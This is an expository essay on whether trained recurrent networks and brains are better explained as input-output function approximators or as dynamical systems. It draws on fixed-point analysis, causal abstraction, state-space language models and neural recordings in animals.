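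A network can also reproduce a system's statistics without accurately predicting its individual trajectory. *Prediction performance of random reservoirs with different topology for nonlinear dynamical systems* (2025) reports this for models of fluid flow. It used reservoir networks, in which the internal connections are random and fixed and only the output connections are trained. Their predictions drifted away from the true time series but still reproduced statistics of the flow. The best network predicted the average velocity profile of a shear flow with an error of 0.05%.

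Matching a system's statistics does not guarantee learning its rule either. Park and colleagues also trained a model to generate data with the same distribution as the Lorenz system, and it largely succeeded. But the model's rule included random noise, which the Lorenz system does not have, and its negative Lyapunov exponent was about −11.8 instead of −14.5.

### Learning the dynamics from data

Researchers in dynamical systems reconstruction train networks with these problems in mind. According to Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, they aim for a model that is topologically equivalent to the observed system. Loosely, the trajectories of the two systems can be paired one to one while preserving their direction. The tanh units with w = 0.5 and w = 0.98 are equivalent in this sense, but those with w = 0.98 and w = 1.02 are not. In practice, researchers run the trained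 model for at least a thousand steps, often more than ten thousand, and discard the early steps. They then compare the shape of its attractor, its frequencies and its largest Lyapunov exponent with those of the real system. Durstewitz and colleagues know of no transformer-based model that passes such tests.

They consider the training method far more important than the type of network. Training on long stretches of a chaotic system is difficult because the gradients grow exponentially, as small differences between trajectories do. One remedy, generalised teacher forcing, replaces the model's state z at each step with the mixture (1 − α)z + αd, where d is the state inferred from the data. With α = 1 the model trains only on single steps from correct states, and with α = 0 it runs freely. With an intermediate value, the model's errors still carry over from step to step during training, but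 the data keep it from drifting too far from the real trajectory.

Longer training sequences can help too. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) tested this on two simulated systems with very slow changes, including a neuron that pauses for more than 10,000 steps between bursts of activity. The networks reproduced the long-run behaviour better when they trained on longer sequences, even though the total amount of data stayed the same.

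Park and colleagues supplied the true derivatives, which someone with only measurements doesn't have. Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, get similar information from the data. For each measured state, they find other measured states nearby and train the network so that this group stretches and shrinks as it does in the data. They leave out the closest neighbours because measurement noise would hide how these move apart. In tests on three simulated chaotic systems, the network's derivatives became much more accurate, and its long-run statistics were about as good as those from leading methods that target statistics directly.

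Systems with several attractors are harder. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) argues that each basin of attraction in effect has its own distribution of data, so a model that succeeds in one basin may fail in another. A network trained on the tanh unit with w = 2 using only positive starting values could pass every test on new positive starting values and still have no attractor at −0.96. Most earlier work in the field had tested models on systems with a single attractor, where this problem does not arise.

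In an example from Durstewitz and colleagues, a parameter of a simulated neuron slowly drifted until the neuron crossed a bifurcation and switched from bursts of spikes to continuous spiking. A recurrent network trained only on data from before the switch correctly predicted it. A table of the neuron's earlier inputs and outputs would not contain this switch. But the example involves only one simulated neuron, and they caution that a trained model is not guaranteed to come close to the true rule.

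## Can two systems give the same outputs by different processes?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that is little more than a table of inputs and outputs. It exchanges typed sentences with a judge for an hour. People can type only finitely many conversations in that time, so programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it.

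The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly. But he did not think that every difference in process matters. He wrote that it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but processed information differently. Even someone who doubts his verdict on the machine can accept that it and a person could pass the same test by very different processes.

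The machine would be too large to build. Block considered an estimate that each of the 100 sentences in an hour's conversation could be any of 10¹⁵, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only needs to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is fair, but it leaves open what a machine of realistic size could do. A 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, calls memorisation the best argument against such tests and presents a paper titled "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines". If a real system talks sensibly for an hour about anything the judge brings up, it cannot be using a complete table. If we know roughly how big a system is, we can therefore learn something about its process from its outputs.

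The example does not favour dynamical explanations in particular. Block's machine has a state (the conversation so far) and a rule for updating it, so it is a dynamical system in the weak sense. He also imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. He thought this machine was arguably not intelligent either, although it follows your full physical trajectory.

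### Unrolling a recurrent network

There is a much cheaper way to copy a recurrent network for a limited time, which is to give each time step its own layer. Take the single tanh unit with w = 2, starting in state x₀ and receiving inputs u₁, u₂ and u₃:

x₁ = tanh(2x₀ + u₁)

x₂ = tanh(2x₁ + u₂)

x₃ = tanh(2x₂ + u₃)

The recurrent network uses one unit to compute all three lines, one after another, while the feedforward copy uses three units in a row, one for each line. If x₀ is −0.96 and each input is 1, both networks end at +0.16. The recurrent unit can also process a fourth input, but the copy has no layer for it. The copy needs a layer for every step, so running for 10,000 steps would take 10,000 layers.

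*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses such copies to argue against theories that tie consciousness to feedback connections, since no behavioural test could tell a recurrent system from its feedforward copy. The paper relies mainly on the universal approximation theorem, but the copies that theorem guarantees can be quite different from the unrolled one. The unrolled copy computes the same intermediate values as the original, so one could say that it runs the same process on different hardware. A network with one large hidden layer that approximates x₃ directly from x₀ and the inputs need not compute those intermediate values.

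Their argument explicitly leaves out experiments that measure a system's internal workings, because the brain basis of consciousness is what researchers are trying to find. That reason does not apply to ordinary questions about process, which researchers can answer by looking inside the system. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feedforward chain whose outputs, after a fixed delay, have exactly the same probabilities for every input. No number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish the two. Recording one interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

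Several replies concern how far the equivalence extends. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) accepts that a feedforward network can compute anything a recurrent one can compute in finite time, but notes that the two still differ in implementation. Doerig and colleagues themselves concede that feedforward copies usually need many more neurons, and *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) singles out recurrent networks that no one could realistically unroll. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, reject some of the argument's assumptions. A talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide suggests that the equivalence may hold only for static input-output functions, not for temporal patterns. This objection is too strong for an unrolled copy, which can reproduce a temporal pattern layer by layer if it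 is deep enough. It applies better to a copy that matches only the final output.

The unrolled copy also responds differently to damage. Suppose both networks start at +0.96 and receive no input, so both would normally stay there. We then weaken one connection in each from 2 to 0.5. In the recurrent network, this is the unit's only feedback connection, which it uses at every step. In the copy, it is the connection into the second layer, which the copy uses once.

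| Step or layer | Recurrent unit | Feedforward copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

The recurrent unit loses its memory, but the copy recovers and would return to 0.96 with more layers. Further training can also make the two networks behave differently, because it can change the copy's three weights independently, while the recurrent unit has only one weight to change.

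### One rhythm from many circuits

A small group of nerve cells in the stomach of crabs and lobsters produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the properties of such a circuit have to be set. They modeled the circuit as three neurons connected by seven synapses, with five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from absent to nearly overwhelming. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits.

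About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons and nearly the full range of strengths for six of the seven synapses. The seventh, from the second neuron to the third, had to be weak. Among circuits whose rhythms were within 10% of a chosen example on every feature, most synapses still varied in strength over their full range.

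These were simulations, and in *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) addressed the question with experiments in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*. It is also debatable whether the simulated circuits work by different processes. Their parameters differ, but they all settle into a repeating cycle in which one group of neurons inhibits the others, which then fire as they recover. Many of them would be grouped together if classified by their dynamics, but not if classified by their synapse strengths.

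Disturbing a circuit can reveal differences that don't show in its normal activity. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls these differences "cryptic" and gives the example of injecting current into one neuron of a rhythmic circuit, which shifts the timing of the others by an amount that depends on the connections between them. Temperature can also reveal such differences in real crabs. Lamont Tang and colleagues reported in 2012 that the relative timing of the neurons hardly changes between 7 and 23 °C. Above that range, it varied more from animal to animal, and at extreme temperatures some circuits stopped producing a rhythm until they cooled down. Circuits that look healthy at 15 °C can therefore behave quite differently from one another at 30 °C. The effect also depends on which part of the circuit is disturbed. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes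 in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* found, in a model of the same circuit, that the rhythm tolerates changes to its synapses better than changes to the ion channels of its neurons.

### One task, different dynamics

Marino Pagan and colleagues (2025) looked for different processes in rats that had learned the same decision task. On each trial, a rat heard a series of short sounds, each from the left or the right and each high or low in pitch. Depending on a cue, it had to report either which side most of the sounds came from or which pitch was more common, and ignore the other feature.

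In the theory they tested, the state of the network lies near a line, and its position along the line records the evidence so far. A sound pushes the state by some amount i, often partly off the line. The network's own dynamics then bring the state back to the line, usually at a new position. How far it has moved along the line is s·i, where s describes how the dynamics convert a push in each direction into lasting movement. For the rat to ignore irrelevant sounds, s·i has to be larger when the sound is relevant. The difference between the two contexts is

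Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī,

where Δ marks a difference between contexts and a bar marks an average over them. The first term is a change in the push itself, which can act along the line or off it. The second is a change in how the dynamics respond to the push. This gives three basic solutions, and every network of this kind has to use one of them or a mixture.

If the cue changes the push along the line, the two contexts should differ as soon as a sound arrives. With the other two solutions, the difference should build up gradually as the state moves back to the line. A sound just before the decision has less time to take effect in this way, so the cue should make less difference to the influence of late sounds on the choice. The researchers trained many rats and recorded their neural activity and choices. All the rats performed well, but they differed widely in their mixtures of the three solutions,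 and the neural and behavioural signs of each rat's mixture were related as the theory predicted.

This is stronger evidence for a dynamical description than the stomach circuits are, because the description connects two measurements that we wouldn't otherwise expect to be related. But the rats' outputs were only roughly the same. The rats were similarly accurate but weighted early and late sounds differently, so a detailed enough table of sounds and choices would have shown that they were computing different functions. Without the theory, though, nobody would have had much reason to look for this difference, and the table alone would not be enough to predict how it relates to neural activity.

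### The same picture from two networks

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared networks whose outputs match much more closely. Each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing among random variations. For three of these pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture by gradient descent until it drew nearly the same picture.

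They then displayed each hidden unit's activity as a picture. In the bred skull network, many units show recognisable regularities, such as the face's left-right symmetry. Changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. In the trained network, the hidden pictures look like disorganised patches, and changing a weight usually distorts the skull in ways that have little to do with its parts.

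Kumar and colleagues suspect that disorganised networks are worse at generalising and at learning new things. The comparison makes this plausible, since training works by changing weights, and only the bred network has weights that change one part of the face at a time. But three pictures chosen from a website cannot show how common the problem is, and the visual comparison does not measure its effect on later learning. (Whether the breeding process caused the difference is a question about training history.)

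These networks are feedforward and draw each pixel in a single pass, so they have no memory from one pixel to the next and no attractors to compare. The input-output function leaves out which parts of the network control which parts of the picture. That omission matters, but it concerns the network's organization rather than its dynamics.

### Comparing how activity changes

To find out whether two systems share a process, researchers need a way to compare them that does not depend on matching individual neurons. Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues (2023) proposed dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how activity changes from one moment to the next. It has three steps:

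1. Record the activity of each system over time, and combine the values at each moment with those at several earlier moments into one long vector. The earlier values can stand in for variables that nobody recorded. For example, two successive angles of a pendulum indicate its velocity.
2. For each system, find the table of numbers, or matrix, that best predicts each long vector from the one before it. Call the two matrices A and B. A single matrix can only express a linear rule, but with enough past values it can often approximate a nonlinear system well.
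3. Rotate or reflect the coordinates of the second system until its matrix is as close as possible to that of the first. The remaining difference is the dissimilarity of the two systems:

d(A, B) = min ‖A − C B Cᵀ‖

C ranges over all rotations and reflections, Cᵀ undoes C, and the vertical bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The third step ignores differences that a rotation or reflection can remove. Suppose that at each time step system A multiplies its first variable by 0.9 and its second by 0.5, while system B multiplies its first by 0.5 and its second by 0.9. Swapping the two axes makes the matrices identical, so the distance is 0. If system B instead multiplies its first variable by 0.9 and its second by −0.5, the second variable changes sign at every time step as it shrinks. No rotation or reflection can turn 0.5 into −0.5, and the distance is 1.

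Ostrow and colleagues tested dynamical similarity analysis on three kinds of network: one with two attractors, one with a line of fixed points and one with a single attractor. Each network received inputs chosen to make the average trajectories of all three almost the same. Dynamical similarity analysis could tell the networks apart, but methods that compare only the shape of the activity could not.

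A low distance is evidence of shared dynamics only in the region that the recordings cover. Near +0.96, the tanh unit with w = 2 shrinks small disturbances to about 0.17 of their size at each step. A tanh unit with w = 0.17 does the same near zero. If someone recorded only small disturbances around these two states and subtracted the averages, the method would give a distance near zero, even though the first unit can store a bit and the second loses all trace of its starting state within a few steps.

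### Comparing causes without dynamics

Another approach asks whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which consist of variables and rules for how each depends on others. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if there is a translation between the two that still holds when someone intervenes:

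τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network, such as fixing a unit at some value. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The equation means that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

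In their example, the algorithm receives four inputs that are each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, then returns 1 if both checks have the same result and 0 otherwise. A small feedforward network computes the same function. One of its hidden units receives the first input minus the second, another receives the second minus the first, and both set negative values to zero. These two units therefore have equal values exactly when the first two inputs are equal. Another pair of units does the same for the last two inputs.

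An interchange intervention can test whether the first pair of units plays the role of the first check. An experimenter first runs the network on the input 1, 1, 0, 1. The first check succeeds and the second fails, so the output is 0. The experimenter then runs the network on a second input that begins with 1, 0, records the values of the first pair of units, and puts them into the original run. This corresponds to changing the result of the first check in the algorithm from "equal" to "unequal". Both checks now fail, so the output should change to 1, and in the network it does.

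A different algorithm could compare the first input with the third and the second with the fourth. Its output would always match the original algorithm's, because both in effect test whether the number of 1s is even. But the network's first hidden layer has no units that could compare the first input with the third. Causal abstraction can thus distinguish two processes that compute the same function, without using the concepts of trajectories or attractors.

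He and colleagues applied interchange interventions to 30 recurrent networks trained to track whether a sequence had contained an odd or even number of 1s so far. All 30 were 100% accurate. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer, meaning that replacing their values with values from another sequence switched the output to that sequence's answer in more than 90% of cases. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. So researchers can find differences in internal structure without using dynamical concepts, even in recurrent networks, which are dynamical systems by any definition.

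The translation between network and algorithm needs some limits. Geiger and colleagues warn that with very flexible translations, a network may count as representing too many things. Choosing which variables to match is part of the explanation, just as choosing the state variables is in a dynamical model.

### What differences in structure do not show

Two systems that have always given the same outputs can give different ones after damage or further training, or when they receive unfamiliar inputs. Critics of the function-approximator description often cite this, and they are right that the original input-output table does not predict it. But the missing information may be a synapse strength, a set of hidden units or the steps of an algorithm. For example, the skull networks respond differently to a changed weight, and that difference can be described without referring to states changing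 over time. Showing that internal structure matters is therefore not enough to show that a dynamical description is needed.

Dynamical concepts do capture the structure better for the single tanh unit with w = 2. Without input, the bit that the unit stores (whether its state is positive or negative) is a good causal abstraction of it. But this abstraction fails when pulses arrive. The stored bit is the same at −0.96 and −0.42, yet a pulse of +1 leaves the first state negative and makes the second positive. Adding a variable for how many more pulses the unit needs before it flips repairs the abstraction. But that number depends on the pulse strength, so the repaired version needs a new set of values for each strength, while the unit's equation covers all of them.

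## What have dynamical descriptions explained in trained recurrent networks?

One can work out the attractors of a single tanh unit by hand, but a trained recurrent network may have a thousand units and a million connections. Its training specifies what the outputs should be but not how to produce them. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) introduced a method for finding such a network's fixed points and using them to explain how it performs its task.

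### Finding the states where a network hardly moves

The method starts with a search. Let F(x) be the rate at which the network's state x changes or, for a network that runs in steps, the next state minus the present one. The quantity

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the state changes slowly. A computer takes a state that the network passed through during its task and adjusts that state, leaving the weights alone, until q stops falling. It repeats this from hundreds of other states. Simply running the network would lead to its attractors but not to its saddles, which are fixed points that attract nearby states along some directions and repel them along others.

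One then approximates the transition rule as linear near each fixed point. If the state's displacement from the fixed point is a small vector d, its displacement one step later is about Jd, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the rule's derivatives.

The last step is to calculate the eigenvalues of J. Along certain directions, J only multiplies a displacement by a number λ, the eigenvalue for that direction. After t steps the displacement is λᵗ times its original size, so the test is the same as for the slope of the single tanh unit: it dies out if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1. A saddle has eigenvalues of both kinds. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and mean that the displacement also rotates. (Sussillo and Barak's own networks run in continuous time, where a displacement dies out if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative.)

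Eigenvalues also show how long a network retains information. Half of a displacement is left after t steps when λᵗ = 0.5, so t = ln 0.5 / ln λ. For λ = 0.99, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. For λ = 0.5, it is one step, and after 69 steps less than a billionth of a billionth of the displacement is left.

### Three bits in a thousand units

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits. The network has three input channels, which are silent except for occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and three outputs. Each output has to show the sign of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore the other two, so the network must be able to store any of eight combinations.

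The search started from 600 states the network had passed through while switching between combinations, and it found 26 fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each combination. Another 16 are saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. The last two have four unstable directions each and no obvious function.

The 16 saddles lie on the borders between basins of attraction, as zero does for the single tanh unit with w = 2. A state near such a saddle approaches it along the stable directions and then leaves along the unstable one, toward one of two attractors. To check that the network uses these saddles, Sussillo and Barak took the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and raised the pulse size from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to the saddle, until the network switched to the new attractor.

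The instruction "show the last pulse on each channel" fully describes what the network does with normal pulses, but it doesn't cover a pulse of 0.4, which the task never includes. Someone could test weaker pulses and add the results to the input-output table, but the saddles give a reason to expect a sharp threshold and show in advance where the network's state will change slowly.

Another of their networks had to output the average of the last two pulses, which could be of any size. A perfect solution would need a plane of fixed points, one for each pair of values. The trained network has only two fixed points, but it also has a plane of slow points, where q is small but not zero. The state barely drifts there during a trial of about 30 seconds, so the memory lasts long enough for the task. The slow points show that the stored values would drift during a much longer delay, even though the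 memory would look permanent in a record of such trials.

### Counting good and bad words

The same method works on some networks that process real text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained recurrent networks to read reviews word by word and classify them as positive or negative. In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the network's state.

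When they started the network from typical states and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. They searched for fixed points and found about 500 approximate ones, spread along a curve. This is a line attractor, as in the theory that Pagan and colleagues tested on rats. Words such as "amazing" push the state toward one end and words such as "horrible" toward the other, while neutral words have little effect. The position along the line therefore works as a running count of positive and negative words.

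The eigenvalues show how well the network keeps this count. Maheswaranathan and colleagues converted each one to a time constant, τ = |1/ln|λ||, the number of words after which 37% of a displacement remains. The slowest direction, which runs along the line, has a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two have time constants of about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the slowest direction retains about 84% of the first word's effect, and the next two retain about 17% each.

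A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and adds up a score for each word, gives similar verdicts. It got 93.4% of Yelp reviews right, against 95.1% for the LSTM, and on film reviews from IMDB it beat all the recurrent networks. So someone who studied only the verdicts could well have guessed that the network counts words. But they would have missed how it stores the count and how slowly the count fades. On the linear estimate, the opening of a 2,000-word review would keep only about 14% of its influence, but reviews of ordinary length are too short to reveal this fading.

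The linear description reproduces a single step of the network well, with an error of about 10%, but the errors add up over a whole review and make its classifications much worse than the LSTM's. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so linear dynamics are nearly sufficient for the task, and the poor classifications come from the accumulated approximation errors.

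The main gap in the explanation was word order, since a running count cannot distinguish "not bad" from "bad, not". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied this with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The trained network again has a line attractor, but it also has directions in which displacements fade quickly, some linked to "extremely" and others to "not". The effects of these words can therefore end while the count continues.

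### Do different networks find the same solution?

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks trained on the same task end up with the same fixed points. If they did, one analysis would explain them all. The study trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, including the three-bit task. The networks differed in architecture, squashing function, size and training settings, and each combination was trained from 30 random starts.

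They compared the networks in two ways. First, they aligned the activity of two networks as closely as a linear transformation allows and measured how similar it was. By this measure, networks grouped by architecture and squashing function, and a trained network could resemble an untrained one more than it resembled a trained one with a different squashing function. Second, they mapped each network's fixed points. For each fixed point, they started the network close to it 100 times and recorded which fixed point the network went to. These maps were very similar across architectures in the three-bit task.

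The agreement had exceptions. The method can only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the others, less than 10% of the three-bit networks. In a task that required adding up a noisy signal, the fixed points also depended somewhat on the squashing function. The review *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) nevertheless states as a general result that networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions.

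That claim is too strong, because networks trained with identical settings can reach qualitatively different solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports this for several tasks. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) changed the solutions of 64-unit networks that had already learned the three-bit task and had the usual eight attractors. They moved the weights in small steps along directions that hardly affect the outputs, and corrected any change in the outputs after each step.

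The eight fixed points disappeared, although accuracy stayed above 99.9%. Between pulses, the altered network's state keeps moving within one of eight separate regions, mostly in directions that don't affect the output. Huang and colleagues also steered some networks toward activity or dynamics as different as possible from the original. One of these networks recovered less well when they disturbed its state, and another gradually lost its memories during long delays.

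These results weaken the claim that a task determines a network's dynamics. They also strengthen the case for studying the dynamics of individual networks, because a network's fixed points can't be worked out from its input-output function alone. Ordinary training may still favour fixed points. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) obtained networks without fixed points by penalising similarity to earlier solutions, and some of these did better under difficult conditions outside their training.

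### Parts that several tasks share

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained single networks on 15 tasks, with an extra input indicating the current task. In one task, the network receives a direction, stores it during a delay and responds in the same direction. In the "anti" version, it responds in the opposite direction.

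In both tasks, the network stores the direction in a ring attractor, a circle of fixed points with one position for each direction. During the delay, the ring lies in directions that do not affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates into directions that do. Driscoll and colleagues call a reusable structure of this kind a dynamical motif. To test whether two tasks share one, they changed the input gradually from one task's to the other's, in 5% steps, and followed the fixed points. If these moved smoothly without a bifurcation, they counted the motif as shared. (If a bifurcation did occur, some other path between the two inputs might still avoid it.)

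Shared motifs help explain what happens when part of a network fails. Silencing one group of units harmed only the tasks with a delayed response, because the ring no longer rotated into the output directions. An input-output description of the 15 tasks would not show which of them fail together. An earlier study by Yang and colleagues had already found such groups by checking which units are active in which tasks, so finding the pattern of failures did not require a dynamical analysis, but the fixed points explained why the pattern occurred.

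The motifs also helped predict what a network could learn quickly. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on some of the tasks, froze all their connections and then trained only one new set of input weights for the "anti" memory task. Networks that had learned one task that required responding in the opposite direction and another that required remembering a direction learned the new task about as fast as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to respond in the opposite direction learned it more slowly and less reliably.

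### Larger tasks and inputs that keep changing

Most of these tasks need only a few stored quantities. A network that sorts texts into N categories typically has attractors in a space of N − 1 dimensions, according to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026). With two categories the attractors lie along a line, and with three they form a triangle. If next-word prediction followed the same pattern, its tens of thousands of possible tokens would require about as many dimensions, far too many to inspect this way.

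Fixed points are also most useful when the input is constant. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* notes that the 15-task networks suit the method because their inputs stay constant within each phase of a trial. If an input instead changes every ten steps and the relevant eigenvalue is 0.99, the state covers only about 10% of the distance to each new fixed point before that point moves. The sentiment networks receive a new word at every step, but they usually stay near the line because most words push them only slightly. Driscoll and colleagues warn that their analysis may not work well for tasks such as tracking a moving target.

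Fixed points can be informative even when the network's state stays away from them. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies set by a constant input. Each frequency has a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation. The state circles far from this point, but the point's eigenvalues closely match the frequency.

### State-space models

State-space models are recurrent networks that can process long sequences efficiently, and some of them are large language models. In the simplest kind, each part of the state follows a linear rule:

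h(t) = a h(t−1) + b x(t)

Here x is the input and a is the eigenvalue. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that in state-space models the eigenvalues are parameters of the architecture, so questions about stability are explicit from the start. We can tell how long this part of the state retains its input without linearising anything.

However, *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) observes that storing a bit, as in the three-bit task, requires bistability, which linear systems lack. With a = 1 and b = 1, the pulses +1, +1 and −1 leave the state at 1, as does a single +1, but the correct outputs are −1 and +1 respectively. Mamba, a widely used state-space model, avoids this problem by making a depend on the input. If a is close to 0 when a pulse arrives and close to 1 otherwise, each pulse replaces the old value and then stays in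 the state.

This memory works differently from the attractors in the three-bit network. Nothing pushes a slightly disturbed value back to +1 or −1, and because a is always below 1, the value gradually fades. With a = 0.9999, half of it is left after about 6,930 steps. Stacking layers does not create attractors either. If the same token arrives again and again, the first layer settles into a state that does not depend on what came before. The second layer then receives a nearly constant input and settles too, and so on up the stack. For any constant input, such a model therefore has only one attractor, which contains no information about the earlier text. (This leaves aside the token loop.)

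The eigenvalues of a state-space model still show how long it retains information, but searching for fixed points would reveal little about what it stores. Some researchers have turned to control theory instead. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) measures how strongly each token can change the state of a Mamba model. *X-VMamba* (2025) applies a similar analysis to image models and claims that this turns "opaque function approximators into transparent dynamical systems". But its analysis is linear and treats each layer separately, and the paper acknowledges that it can miss changes to the flow of information.

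Other papers look for fixed points across layers instead of across the text. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) studies when the vectors for all the tokens would converge to a single point if a Mamba model had unlimited depth. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports repeating cycles of states in transformers that run the same layers several times.

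## Do brains behave as dynamical accounts predict?

Researchers can read every weight in an artificial network and search it for fixed points directly. In a brain, they usually record only a small share of the neurons and know little about how these connect, so they have to test a dynamical account by what it predicts about neural activity. Athalye and colleagues write the transition rule for a population of neurons as

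x(t+1) = h(x(t)) + input + noise,

where x lists the activity of each neuron at one moment. If the wiring determines h, and h has a strong effect compared with the inputs, then some sequences of activity should be hard or impossible to produce. Activity should also return along predictable paths after a disturbance.

Suppose two numbers describe the population, and h rotates the state 30° anticlockwise around the origin at every step. Without any input, the state moves from (1, 0) to (0.87, 0.50). To rotate clockwise, it would have to move to (0.87, −0.50). That takes an input of (0, −1), which is as large as the state, and every later step needs another input of the same size. If no other part of the brain can supply such inputs, the population can't go through its states in reverse order.

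If each neuron's activity depended only on the movement the animal currently intends, there would be no such limit. An animal that can intend two movements in one order could also intend them in the opposite order, and the corresponding neural activity would occur in that order too.

### Asking monkeys to reverse their neural activity

Emily Oby and colleagues (2025) tested this with a brain-computer interface, which records neurons in the motor cortex and turns their activity into cursor movements. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025), rhesus monkeys first moved the cursor in ways that followed the natural sequence of their neural activity. The researchers then challenged them to move it along paths that required the activity to run backwards or veer sideways from its usual course.

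The interface matters because the researchers decide how neural activity moves the cursor. The mechanics of the arm may prevent a monkey from reversing an arm movement, but a cursor has no joints or mass to limit its movement.

The monkeys saw how the cursor responded and could earn a reward, but even after extended practice they could not change the sequences. In *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity*, Pecchia quotes Byron Yu, one of the researchers, as calling the sequences "obligatory on a one-to-two-hour timescale".

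It is hard to prove that an animal can't do something. The feedback and the reward make it less likely that the monkeys failed for lack of information or motivation, but weeks of training might still have changed the sequences. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, therefore concludes only that the sequences can't change rapidly. The experiment also doesn't show which connections impose the order. They could lie within the motor cortex or form a longer loop through other parts of the brain.

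Even so, the result supports a dynamical description more directly than a good fit to recordings would. A table matching intended movements to neural responses gives no reason to expect that the brain can't produce the same responses in some orders. Constraints on activity may also have practical uses. Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues (2025), in *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*, built a program that assumes such constraints when estimating movements from neural activity. It beat more flexible machine-learning methods in 37 of 42 comparisons.

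But the motor cortex is not an autonomous system. If it were, its state at the start of a movement would determine how the rest of the movement unfolded. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied people who moved a cursor through a brain-machine interface for between a few hundred milliseconds and several seconds. Movements in the same direction began from the same neural state whatever their duration, and during long movements the activity was sustained, as if the dynamics had paused. Something other than the starting state, presumably an input, must therefore have determined how long a movement lasted.

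### Where do the rotations in motor cortex come from?

Researchers have argued for years about how much of the activity in motor cortex comes from its own connections. Most once assumed that neurons there represent features of a movement, such as its direction or speed. The idea that motor cortex is a dynamical system appeared as early as 1992, but according to the Simons Foundation (2020), it was hard to test until researchers could record many neurons at once.

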